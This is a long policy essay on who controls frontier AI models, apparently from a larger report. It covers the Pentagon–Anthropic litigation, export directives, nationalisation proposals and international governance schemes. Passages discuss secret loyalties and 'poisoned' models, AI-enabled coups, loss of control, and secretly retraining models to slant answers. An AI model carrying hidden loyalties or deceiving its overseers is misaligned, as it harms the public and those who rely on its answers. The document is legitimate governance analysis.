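By late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled that all three were unlawful. The Pentagon's entire explanation was a four-page memo by its technology chief, Emil Michael, who had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that a new contract was "very close". Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that Hegseth had no authority to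 order contractors to boycott the company. She rejected a claim, based on the steel case, that Trump had exceeded his powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The evidence in her court also shows that once Anthropic has delivered Claude to the Pentagon, it can't see what the Pentagon asks, change the Pentagon's copy or switch it off. Its usage rules are only terms in a contract. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later dropped this claim and argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". So a state that holds a copy of a model can keep using it without the developer's cooperation, but it has to test or trust each new version. This problem is much like the public's worry about secret loyalties, because neither the state nor the public can easily tell what a developer has trained into a model.

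The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. It also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

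The Pentagon can seriously argue that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, the military can't be sure what it can rely on. Joel Thayer makes this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Michael said Anthropic's executives had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Few armed forces would accept that from a company that made their engines. But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by buying from someone else, as Amodei had suggested.

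The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond this dispute, because almost every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that would cut off service over an unpaid bill is now also a supply-chain risk. The law firm also notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the majority cited.

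On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael was still calling Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

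Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A government's power as a customer is limited if the developer has enough other customers. Hegseth's wider ban might have changed that, but Lin blocked it within about a month.

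### The directive of 12 June

In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to general users. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, was available to a smaller group. A legal analysis published by Mondaq calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

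The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Americans therefore lost access to models the order did not forbid them to use, and companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

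The government was concerned about a possible way to get around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that the company had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because publishing the method could help hackers.

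The shutdown was temporary, but it showed that a rule restricting only some users can cut off everyone if the company can't tell those users from the rest. A government could use such a rule to withdraw a model from its own citizens without forbidding them to use it.

### Speed and appeal

The government acted much faster than the courts. Agencies began carrying out Trump's order within hours, but Lin took about a month to block it and six months to issue a final ruling. In June, Anthropic announced the directive and its response on the same day.

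The designation under the 2018 Act remained in force throughout. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend it, citing the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had told its departments on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon might by then have replaced Claude.

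Appeals did stop the broadest measures. But as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe, the government needed to win only once. It can use several laws at the same time, and the company has to defeat each one. If a company had an independent 60 per cent chance in each of two cases, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of winning both. (The percentages are for illustration.)

These disputes were about weapons, surveillance and hacking, where courts usually give a government more freedom, and not about what a model says on public affairs. An order to change a model's account of an election would raise a much more obvious free-speech problem, and an American court might stop it sooner. But the June directive shows that officials can get a frontier model withdrawn from public use almost at once. A government that disliked a model's answers could do the same and cite security, and a court might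 take months to decide whether that was the real reason.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration also reached a voluntary accord with leading technology companies. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the government no veto over releases.

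On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. A few days earlier he had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and with Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also be members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

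The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It will also review how agencies learn about AI breaches and other failures, and how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has. This could lead to more use of tools such as export controls, which don't need a new vote in Congress. But Clayton has stressed the risk of "not being first", so he may oppose anything that would slow American companies down.

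### Control by small steps

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes, and rarely with a seizure. By this definition, Kalash argues, it has already started. The US government has taken a stake in the chip company Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. A company might welcome such a deal if it wins public support or makes harsh regulation less likely.

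Kalash finds a similar trend elsewhere, although the form of control varies:

| Place | Main approach | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| China | State-led industrial policy, with registration of public chatbots before release | A veto over what reaches the public |
| Gulf states | Investment through sovereign wealth funds | Ownership, and the rights that come with it |
| India | Public money and compute for local developers, with a possible small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI | Bargaining power over the companies it supports |
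| European Union | Public funding for large AI data centres | A say in who gets compute |

China's government has the most direct influence over chatbots' answers, because its content rules also apply to private companies. A European government that helps pay for a data centre has no comparable control over the models that run there.

Kalash's definition of nationalisation is therefore too broad for the question of who shapes a model's answers. A government with 5 per cent of a company's shares and no votes can't change a system prompt. Subsidies and stakes could even make power less concentrated if they helped new developers compete with the largest ones.

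The concern is more serious when one government has several of these roles at once. A government that is a company's shareholder, largest customer, export regulator and competition authority could reward or punish it in many ways that don't look like payment for a favour. In Besley and Prat's model, this makes it cheaper to give an owner a benefit, and so to buy the owner's silence.

A stake also gives the government a reason to protect the company. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion, and a competition ruling that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public $5 billion. Kalash would place any stake in a separate public fund with few or no votes and no power over the models' outputs. This would limit the government's influence as a shareholder, but the government would still decide whether the company could export its models or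 sell them to the army.

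## Whether a state monopoly would weaken or strengthen the checks on power

A state monopoly over the most capable models could reduce the concentration of power or increase it, depending on what it replaces. If one company were already far ahead of its rivals, a government that took it over would at least have to face voters. If five companies were still competing, a state takeover would replace five owners with one.

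| What the state monopoly replaces | What people gain | What people lose | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with no close rival | Elections and constitutional limits on the owner | A government that can restrain the owner from outside | Could go either way |
| Several competing companies | An end to the race between them | Rivals that can expose one another and give different answers | Higher |
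| Several states, if one of them gains a monopoly over the whole world | An end to the race between states | Foreign models, and governments strong enough to resist | Much higher |

The leading American AI companies were within months of one another in 2026, so a state monopoly is best compared today with several companies rather than one. If AI research accelerated so much that one company pulled years ahead, someone who opposes a state takeover now could consistently support one then.

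### Elections

The democratic case for public ownership starts from the fact that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), national security journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that "oligarchs" shouldn't control it. He had argued a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, that only the state has enough power to match theirs. When some readers took his 2026 column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, because control of AI is a question of sovereignty.

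Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder alternative to a state monopoly. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares, and the government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considers bad for citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). This would put officials on the board of every large developer.

Some of the industry's leaders take the idea of nationalisation seriously. In March 2026 Sam Altman, whose company would lose its independence under such a plan, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Futurism reports. He added that this didn't seem likely on the current trajectory, and that he wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. By June, Alex Karp, who runs the defence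 software company Palantir, was warning other executives that supporters of nationalisation had the momentum (Fortune (2026)).

An advantage of public control is that every citizen can vote, including people who don't use a chatbot themselves but whose neighbours get all their news from one. Customers can put pressure on a private company by leaving, but people who never use its products have no say in what it does.

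But voters can only punish a government for things they find out about. If they ask the government's own model whether the government has done well, the election depends on a source that the incumbents control. Elections are also infrequent compared with the pace of AI progress. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a model trained at the end of a president's four-year term would use about 50,000 times as much effective compute as one trained at the start.

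In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and partial government stakes. He argues that companies in a market discover what works by trying different things, whereas under nationalisation officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows that such control endangers speech as well as innovation, and he prefers broad taxes or general regulations.

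Reason makes a related point about Facebook. In the 2010s many people believed that its dominance would last unless Washington intervened, but then teenagers lost interest in it. Both arguments are strong when users have alternatives, but much weaker when a company has no close rival, because it might then stay dominant for years whether its users liked it or not.

### Courts

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the government should lead the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. He puts a good deal of trust in courts, constitutional limits and generals who would refuse illegal orders, because they have restrained American governments for a very long time. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".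 He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

Aschenbrenner adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons. That is a good argument about weapons, but it doesn't carry over easily to information. A frontier model could be both a weapon and, unlike a nuclear warhead, the source that millions of people use to judge the government that controls it.

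Ackerman's plan shows how a takeover could weaken the courts before the government owned anything. The Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling is an obstacle to the plan, so he counts on judges' reluctance to intervene when a government cites national security. If that isn't enough, he suggests threatening to pack the Supreme Court, or actually packing it, by adding enough judges to outvote the existing ones. A government that succeeded would have removed much of the legal protection against its own misuse of AI, and the next president would inherit both the models and the weakened court.

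Even an independent court might do little about a state model's answers. The First Amendment limits what the American government can do to other people's speech, but courts generally let the government choose its own message. Officials could argue that a state model's answers are the government's own speech, but it's unclear whether a court would agree.

A monopoly would also remove an outside investigator. Federal prosecutors can charge a private company that breaks federal law, but if the federal government ran the only frontier project, the prosecutors and the project's managers would both answer to the president. Congress could still investigate if it knew what to look for. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and suggests that the Senate should have to confirm an AI project's key officials.

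### Rival developers

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the most careful comparison of one project with several, finds three ways that merging the Western developers would concentrate power.

The merged project would have no rivals with the expertise to notice its misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Competing companies also have some incentive to guarantee that their models serve users and not the developer, whereas a monopoly could drop that guarantee without losing customers to a rival.

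People outside the project would probably get worse AI, because a single project could keep its best model for itself. Competition between companies pushes good models onto the market sooner and at lower prices, since a company that holds back its best model risks losing business to one that doesn't.

The project would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited time could supervise one project much more closely than five. The government and the project would then be less able to check each other.

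A government could design a single project to avoid some of this. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and it could directly limit the project's influence over public opinion by barring it from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Forethought considers these protections less robust than having several projects, because rules for a state project work only if somebody enforces them, whereas a company that hoards its best model automatically loses money. The group has seen no convincing plan for restraining a project that has already become very powerful.

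The paper's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. But it expresses much more confidence that the answer is unclear, and it argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project under strict limits might be better than several companies under careless regulation.

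Forethought's argument about exposure is especially strong for information. A rival may need technical details that only insiders have to show that a model is dangerous, but it can show that a model slants an answer by asking both models the same question and publishing the replies. However, rivals are of little use when they all lean the same way, and a change of owner wouldn't necessarily fix that.

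### People who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could seize power if AI did the work instead. It identifies three dangers: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them, someone could hide secret loyalties in a model, and a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Each of them applies to both kinds of owner, but in different ways:

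| Danger | Under a company's leaders | Under a head of state |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who might refuse | They can replace their own staff, but they have no army | He can order obedient AI into the army and civil service, often legally |
| Secret loyalties | They could hide one in a model they sell to the army | He could have one inserted, with no rival developer able to look for it |
| Exclusive access | Competition gives them a reason to sell their best model | With a monopoly, nothing forces him to share it |

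Automation weakens Aschenbrenner's argument for state control. He relies on generals to refuse illegal orders, but he also says that a chief executive could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI would already be doing their jobs. If AI can replace a company's engineers, it can probably replace many of the people a general commands. A state with automated armed forces would have lost one of the safeguards that make him prefer the state.

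Staff have already stopped at least one project to censor information. In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Many protested, and Google later dropped it. If a company or government needed only a dozen people for such a project, that group would be less likely to include someone who objected.

Public service might attract people more willing to object. American officials and soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution, and employees of a private company usually don't. But their willingness to object only helps while people, rather than AI, do the work. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and independent experts to test the models for secret loyalties. If there are several developers, some of those experts could come from a rival.

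A rough calculation shows how much public ownership would have to improve elections and courts to make up for the loss of rivals. Suppose an abuse of power succeeds only if voters, courts, rival developers and staff all fail to stop it. Give voters, courts and rivals a 50 per cent chance each of stopping it, and give staff only 20 per cent, because AI does most of their work. The abuse then succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A monopoly removes the rivals, and the figure rises to 20 per cent. To bring it back to 10, voters and courts would each need about a 65 per cent chance of stopping the abuse. (These percentages are invented, and treating the four checks as independent is generous, since voters and judges both need someone to tell them what happened.)

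### Openness

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, thinks secrecy is a danger under both state and private ownership. In the project's 2025 *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the gap to grow once AI can do most of the research, because leaders will fear public alarm, competitors and being shut down. METR has since found that Anthropic had internal models better than any it had released.

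Kokotajlo expects a company in this position to tell the White House. If the company hid the project from the president and an employee went public, the president might shut it down. If he had already approved it, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The White House could also help prevent leaks or discredit leakers. So in a secret project, a few executives and officials might end up protecting each other even if the company stayed private.

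These few people would also decide what the AI may say. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a model's research reaches a conclusion that is politically very inconvenient for those in charge. They would have to decide whether to accept the conclusion or retrain the model until it stops stating it, and whether to tell anyone else. If they retrained it and told no one, the public would never know that the model had first given a different answer.

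Defenders of secrecy usually argue that openness helps foreign enemies. Kokotajlo replies that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from Stalin, and he expects China to learn the main facts about an American AI project by spying. If he is right, secrecy would mostly keep the public uninformed.

Kokotajlo wants developers to publish how capable their best internal models are and why they consider them safe. They would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers test these models under supervision, and let employees criticise the safety case in public. He doesn't want developers to publish everything, since terrorists could use a model's parameters. He accepts that his proposal would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, and he isn't confident about the details.

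A state project could adopt all of these measures. It could also classify the results, and an employee who revealed them might then go to prison. Companies can sue people who break confidentiality agreements but can't prosecute them.

### What a central authority can know

Central power has long been limited by what rulers can know. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could direct a whole economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal to which products, and a haulier knows which lorries return half empty. Rulers who wanted a working economy therefore had a practical reason to leave many decisions to others, even if nobody had the courage to defy them.

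In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could remove much of this obstacle. It turns knowledge that used to exist only in people's minds into data that a head office can store and copy, and it lets the office analyse far more data at once.

Their model compares two ways of running a business such as a chain of cafés. If local managers own the equipment, they have a stronger incentive to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they could still earn something from it if they fell out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the equipment, it can coordinate all the cafés. For *N* equally productive managers, central ownership is sure to create more value when:

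λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Here *K* is the number of cafés that headquarters can coordinate. λ (lambda) is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes with that coordination. α (alpha) is the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that would remain without headquarters.

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only 10 of them, coordination must make effort more than 12 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters coordinate all 100, a productivity gain of about 20 per cent is enough.

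Some businesses began to centralise long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has grown from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This growth fits the theory, though other things may also have helped large retailers.

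Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions might stay local. AI can do badly in rare situations with little data, and people may still be better at reading faces. Laws may require a human decision, or people may want one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

Their model is about firms, and applying it to a state adds a difficulty. A regional official who could lose his job over a bad harvest has a reason to report a good one, and using AI to process his report faster won't make it accurate. Satellite pictures might show how large the harvest was, but they can't show what people think of a law. A government that suppresses criticism loses some information about public opinion, as China's may when Chinese chatbots refuse to help with complaints.

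Where AI does overcome the knowledge problem, power could become more dangerous because those who hold it could use it more effectively. Some governments have tolerated markets and a partly free press because these gave them knowledge they couldn't get otherwise. A government that could get the same knowledge from its own systems would have less reason to tolerate either. The same applies to a very large company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that firms whose AI handles search and summaries are becoming gatekeepers of public debate.

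### Theft, races and loss of control

Many supporters of a single project worry mainly about other dangers, which could be serious enough to outweigh everything above. Anyone who steals a model's parameters has a complete copy of it. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't protect them against all-out Chinese espionage without help from American intelligence agencies. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and secure buildings, and the data centres would need physical protection. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary.

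He also fears that competing companies will neglect safety to stay ahead. A single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run, with ambiguous evidence and a foreign rival close behind. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for this. But he isn't confident that a government would be competent, and calls that perhaps the most important open question.

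Forethought accepts that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources for defending them. But it argues that the project would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might be stronger and start earlier, and that a very large project could have as many people and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. The government could instead give several companies the same protection, or require it of them. Forethought says its researchers aren't security experts and could be wrong about this.

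Forethought is less worried about races between American companies, because regulators could slow all of them down and because companies also compete to look safe. A merger might make the race with China worse. China could merge its own developers in response, and an American government that had created a project to win might find it hard to pause. But combining all the American chips could produce a lead large enough for the project to pause without falling behind. Forethought accepts that a single project might reduce the danger if China lacked the chips to respond.

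Whether to merge AI projects into one depends heavily on how likely someone thinks it is that people will lose control of AI. Suppose that a single project would cut this risk by 30 per cent but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 5 per cent, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the initial risk of losing control at 20 per cent should favour the merger, because it lowers the total risk from 22 to 19 per cent. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent should oppose the merger, because it raises the total from 7 to 8.5 per cent. The two effects cancel out at 10 per cent.

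These numbers are also invented, but people who work on AI disagree in roughly this range. Forethought's researchers put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Ackerman. A critic could therefore accept everything Forethought says about power and still want a single project, but would also have to show that merging the companies substantially reduces the risk, which Forethought doubts.

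Aschenbrenner considers some form of government project inevitable and expects it by 2027 or 2028. He thinks a joint venture with AI and cloud companies is more likely than state ownership. Forethought isn't convinced that there will be only one developer. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but a second can survive as long as total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If the market were worth $250 billion and training cost $100 billion, two developers could each earn $125 billion and make a profit.

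Aschenbrenner also expects the monopoly to be temporary. He thinks private companies would return to civilian uses once the danger had passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. A temporary monopoly would do less harm to public debate, but the government would have to decide that the danger was over and give up a great deal of power.

### Who could publish a contrary answer

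Suppose a state model tells millions of people that a recent war was unavoidable, and someone has good evidence that it wasn't. Several kinds of people could still say so under a state monopoly, but with different tools and different risks:

| Who disagrees | Best model available | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist or historian | An open-weight model, if one is needed at all | Low where the press is free |
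| Someone running a model at home | An older or foreign open-weight model | Low, unless the government bans such models |
| A user of a foreign chatbot | Possibly a frontier model, with its own country's slant | Depends on whether the government forbids access |
| A company that adapts the state's model | Nearly the best | It could lose its access |
| A private developer | Anything below the legal limit | High if it trains something better |
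| An employee of the state project | The best | Prosecution, if the evidence is secret |

The people with the best models would tend to face the greatest risks. How much this matters depends on the question. A two-year-old model with access to a search engine could find and summarise the evidence about the war. But if the proof were scattered across 10 million documents, perhaps only a much better model could piece it together, and only the government would have such a model.

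In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into public agencies if they fail financially. Congress would oversee the agencies, and their models would be open. They expect that some private labs might remain, so this wouldn't be a monopoly, and outsiders could check the public models against others. The plan could leave the public with more independent sources than if the two companies had closed.

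Under a real monopoly, open models would probably fall further behind than they are today, because their developers might not be able to copy a secret state project's methods or its models' answers. Aschenbrenner expects open models to trail by a couple of years.

The ban could also reach more people over time. Suppose the government limits training compute to keep one dangerous capability out of private hands. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the limit has to fall 81-fold in four years to have the same effect. A rule that at first applied to a few large data centres could eventually apply to universities and small companies, including some that only wanted to build a different source of information.

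If several private companies had frontier models, a user could get a contrary answer from a rival's model the same day, at no legal risk. The government could still interfere, as the June directive showed, but people noticed when Anthropic's models disappeared. A government could change an answer in its own model without sending an order to any company, and people outside the project might never find out. A single private company could change answers just as secretly, but a government that didn't own it could at least demand to see its records.

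## Arrangements between a few companies and one state

Control over AI models doesn't have to rest with a few companies or one government. Some proposals would spread ownership of the hardware or the companies more widely. Others would leave the owners in place but make it harder for them to secretly change a model's answers.

### Open models and national versions

An organisation now backs LeCun's idea of many assistants built on an open model. In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 members, launched Project Tapestry with LeCun as its chief science adviser. Universities, companies and governments would train one open base model together. Each could then build its own version to suit its language, culture and political views, according to Maddyness.

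The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a method in which each partner keeps its sensitive data on its own computers and trains a copy of a shared model there. Each partner sends only the changed parameters to a central system, which merges them with the other partners' changes and returns an improved model. A national archive could therefore help train the model without handing its documents to anyone. The model might still memorise private documents and repeat them to strangers. In the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM lists this among the project's hard problems.

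The first results came out on 1 September from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. When the researchers halved the number of merges but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. A country with little hardware might therefore contribute data but have little effect on the shared model.

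If the Tapestry project works, partners could pool their chips to build a model that none of them could build alone, and many groups would control their own post-training. Success wouldn't ensure that people use the resulting models. The project plans to build a small base model by the end of 2026 and attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it can find enough compute, data and money.

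Some national models already exist. French Tech Journal reports that LeCun pointed to a Swiss model from ETH Zurich and EPFL, the United Arab Emirates' K2 and India's BharatGen. They give people a source that doesn't depend on an American or Chinese company's choices, but a government that pays for a model may want a say in its answers. A white paper from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser argues for models that match "national priorities". In India, those priorities include support for languages that foreign developers neglect. A government that punishes its critics could use the same phrase to justify rules like China's.

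National versions of one base model may also share its mistakes, even if a different government has set each version's values.

Publishing a model's parameters also spreads any dangerous abilities it has. A company can refuse a suspicious customer or switch a model off, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded. Those strangers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

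LeCun replies that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist the printing press, and that email brought spam and scams, which people learned to handle. He accepts that AI has risks that people must reduce, but he calls limiting access to a select few a form of control. His comparison works well for ordinary information but less well for a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, because a book can only describe an attack, while such a model can carry one out.

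Restricting the best models mostly delays the spread of their hacking abilities, since open-weight models have been matching them within 4 to 10 months. The delay still gives people time to repair their software. A country could also publish a model somewhat behind the frontier, which would be good enough for most public information and add fewer new dangers. But the AI Alliance is aiming for the frontier, and it says performance is the path to sovereignty.

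### Public computing power

Governments can also lend chips to universities and small developers, or pay for the chips they use. This would make it easier to build a model without renting from a hyperscaler, but it would do little about the assistants people already use.

The amounts of publicly funded computing power are small so far. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the British government funded, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. By the end of that year, Anthropic was using more than 200 times as much computing power, and Google owned about 900 times as much.

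India awarded the BharatGen consortium $112 million, the largest grant in its programme for building AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. The grant would have paid for about six days of Anthropic's cloud compute in 2025. LeCun told a United Nations audience that most countries cannot afford or justify building their own large language model, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026).

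Public compute can't produce many frontier models at this scale, but it can support smaller projects. Tilde's model for European languages needed only a few hundred chips, and a modest public cluster could let universities check many assistants for slant.

If a ministry hands out the chips, the main danger is that every developer who needs them will depend on it, which gives the ministry power over them all. Long-term grants from a committee that ministers can't dismiss would reduce this risk.

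### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would leave AI development to companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The government where a company is based could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. No single country could own more than a set share, for example 20 per cent.

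To make the promise harder to break, the company could place data centres in several countries and give a group of governments digital keys to them. Suppose 12 governments each send a regular signal, and the data centres stop if fewer than five signals arrive. Any eight governments could shut them down together, but seven couldn't. This would protect investors from a seizure. It would do much less for users, because a government can't use a shutdown key to correct a slanted answer. Eight governments could, however, threaten a shutdown to demand a different answer.

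Bostrom argues that a project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares such a project with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score about 0.96.

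Those figures measure share ownership, which can be very different from control of the company. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share has 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. A handful of people could therefore decide what a company's model says, even if the company had millions of owners.

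Even with equal votes, wealthier people would have more influence. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little say, but he thinks they would probably have even less under an American state project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and pension funds could also buy shares on their behalf.

He wants influential people in many countries to invest so that they would oppose a government seizure of the company. Their investment would also give them a reason to protect the company from regulators and embarrassing publicity. He expects AI to move too fast for ordinary regulation and suggests putting government representatives inside the company. They could react more quickly, but a company and a government that work this closely may be less willing to expose each other.

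Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. That choice matters more for public information than how many people own shares, because a single company is still only one source of answers, however many shareholders it has.

### An international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project that would put the most capable models under a group of governments. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later. Members would hire one or more companies to build the models and would ban other large training runs unless the project approved them.

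The plan borrows from Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network. Its members mostly had votes in proportion to how much they invested and how much they used the system, although in one of its two governing bodies each country had one vote. American influence was strongest at the start and declined later. In the AI version, ownership would look like this:

| Owner | Share (per cent) |
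|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founding members together | 15 |
| All countries in good standing | 10 |
| Other members and companies that buy in | 23 |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, and the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass them without other members. Company shares would carry no votes, so if companies bought 10 of the last 23 percentage points and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to about 58 per cent. Forethought's summary also requires six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision, but its draft treaty does not.

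Major decisions would include when to release a model and which limits to put on its values. Those limits should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. This would protect against a president who wants a model to serve him. But a smaller change, such as how the model describes a particular war, might count as an ordinary decision that the United States could make by itself. The rule also doesn't cover a slant that favours all the founders. For example, if the project had made a serious mistake, all nine governments might prefer the model not to mention it.

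Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and could shut down the project's data centres. This would make it harder for one government to take the model for itself, although Forethought admits that the United States might reject the shutdown switches.

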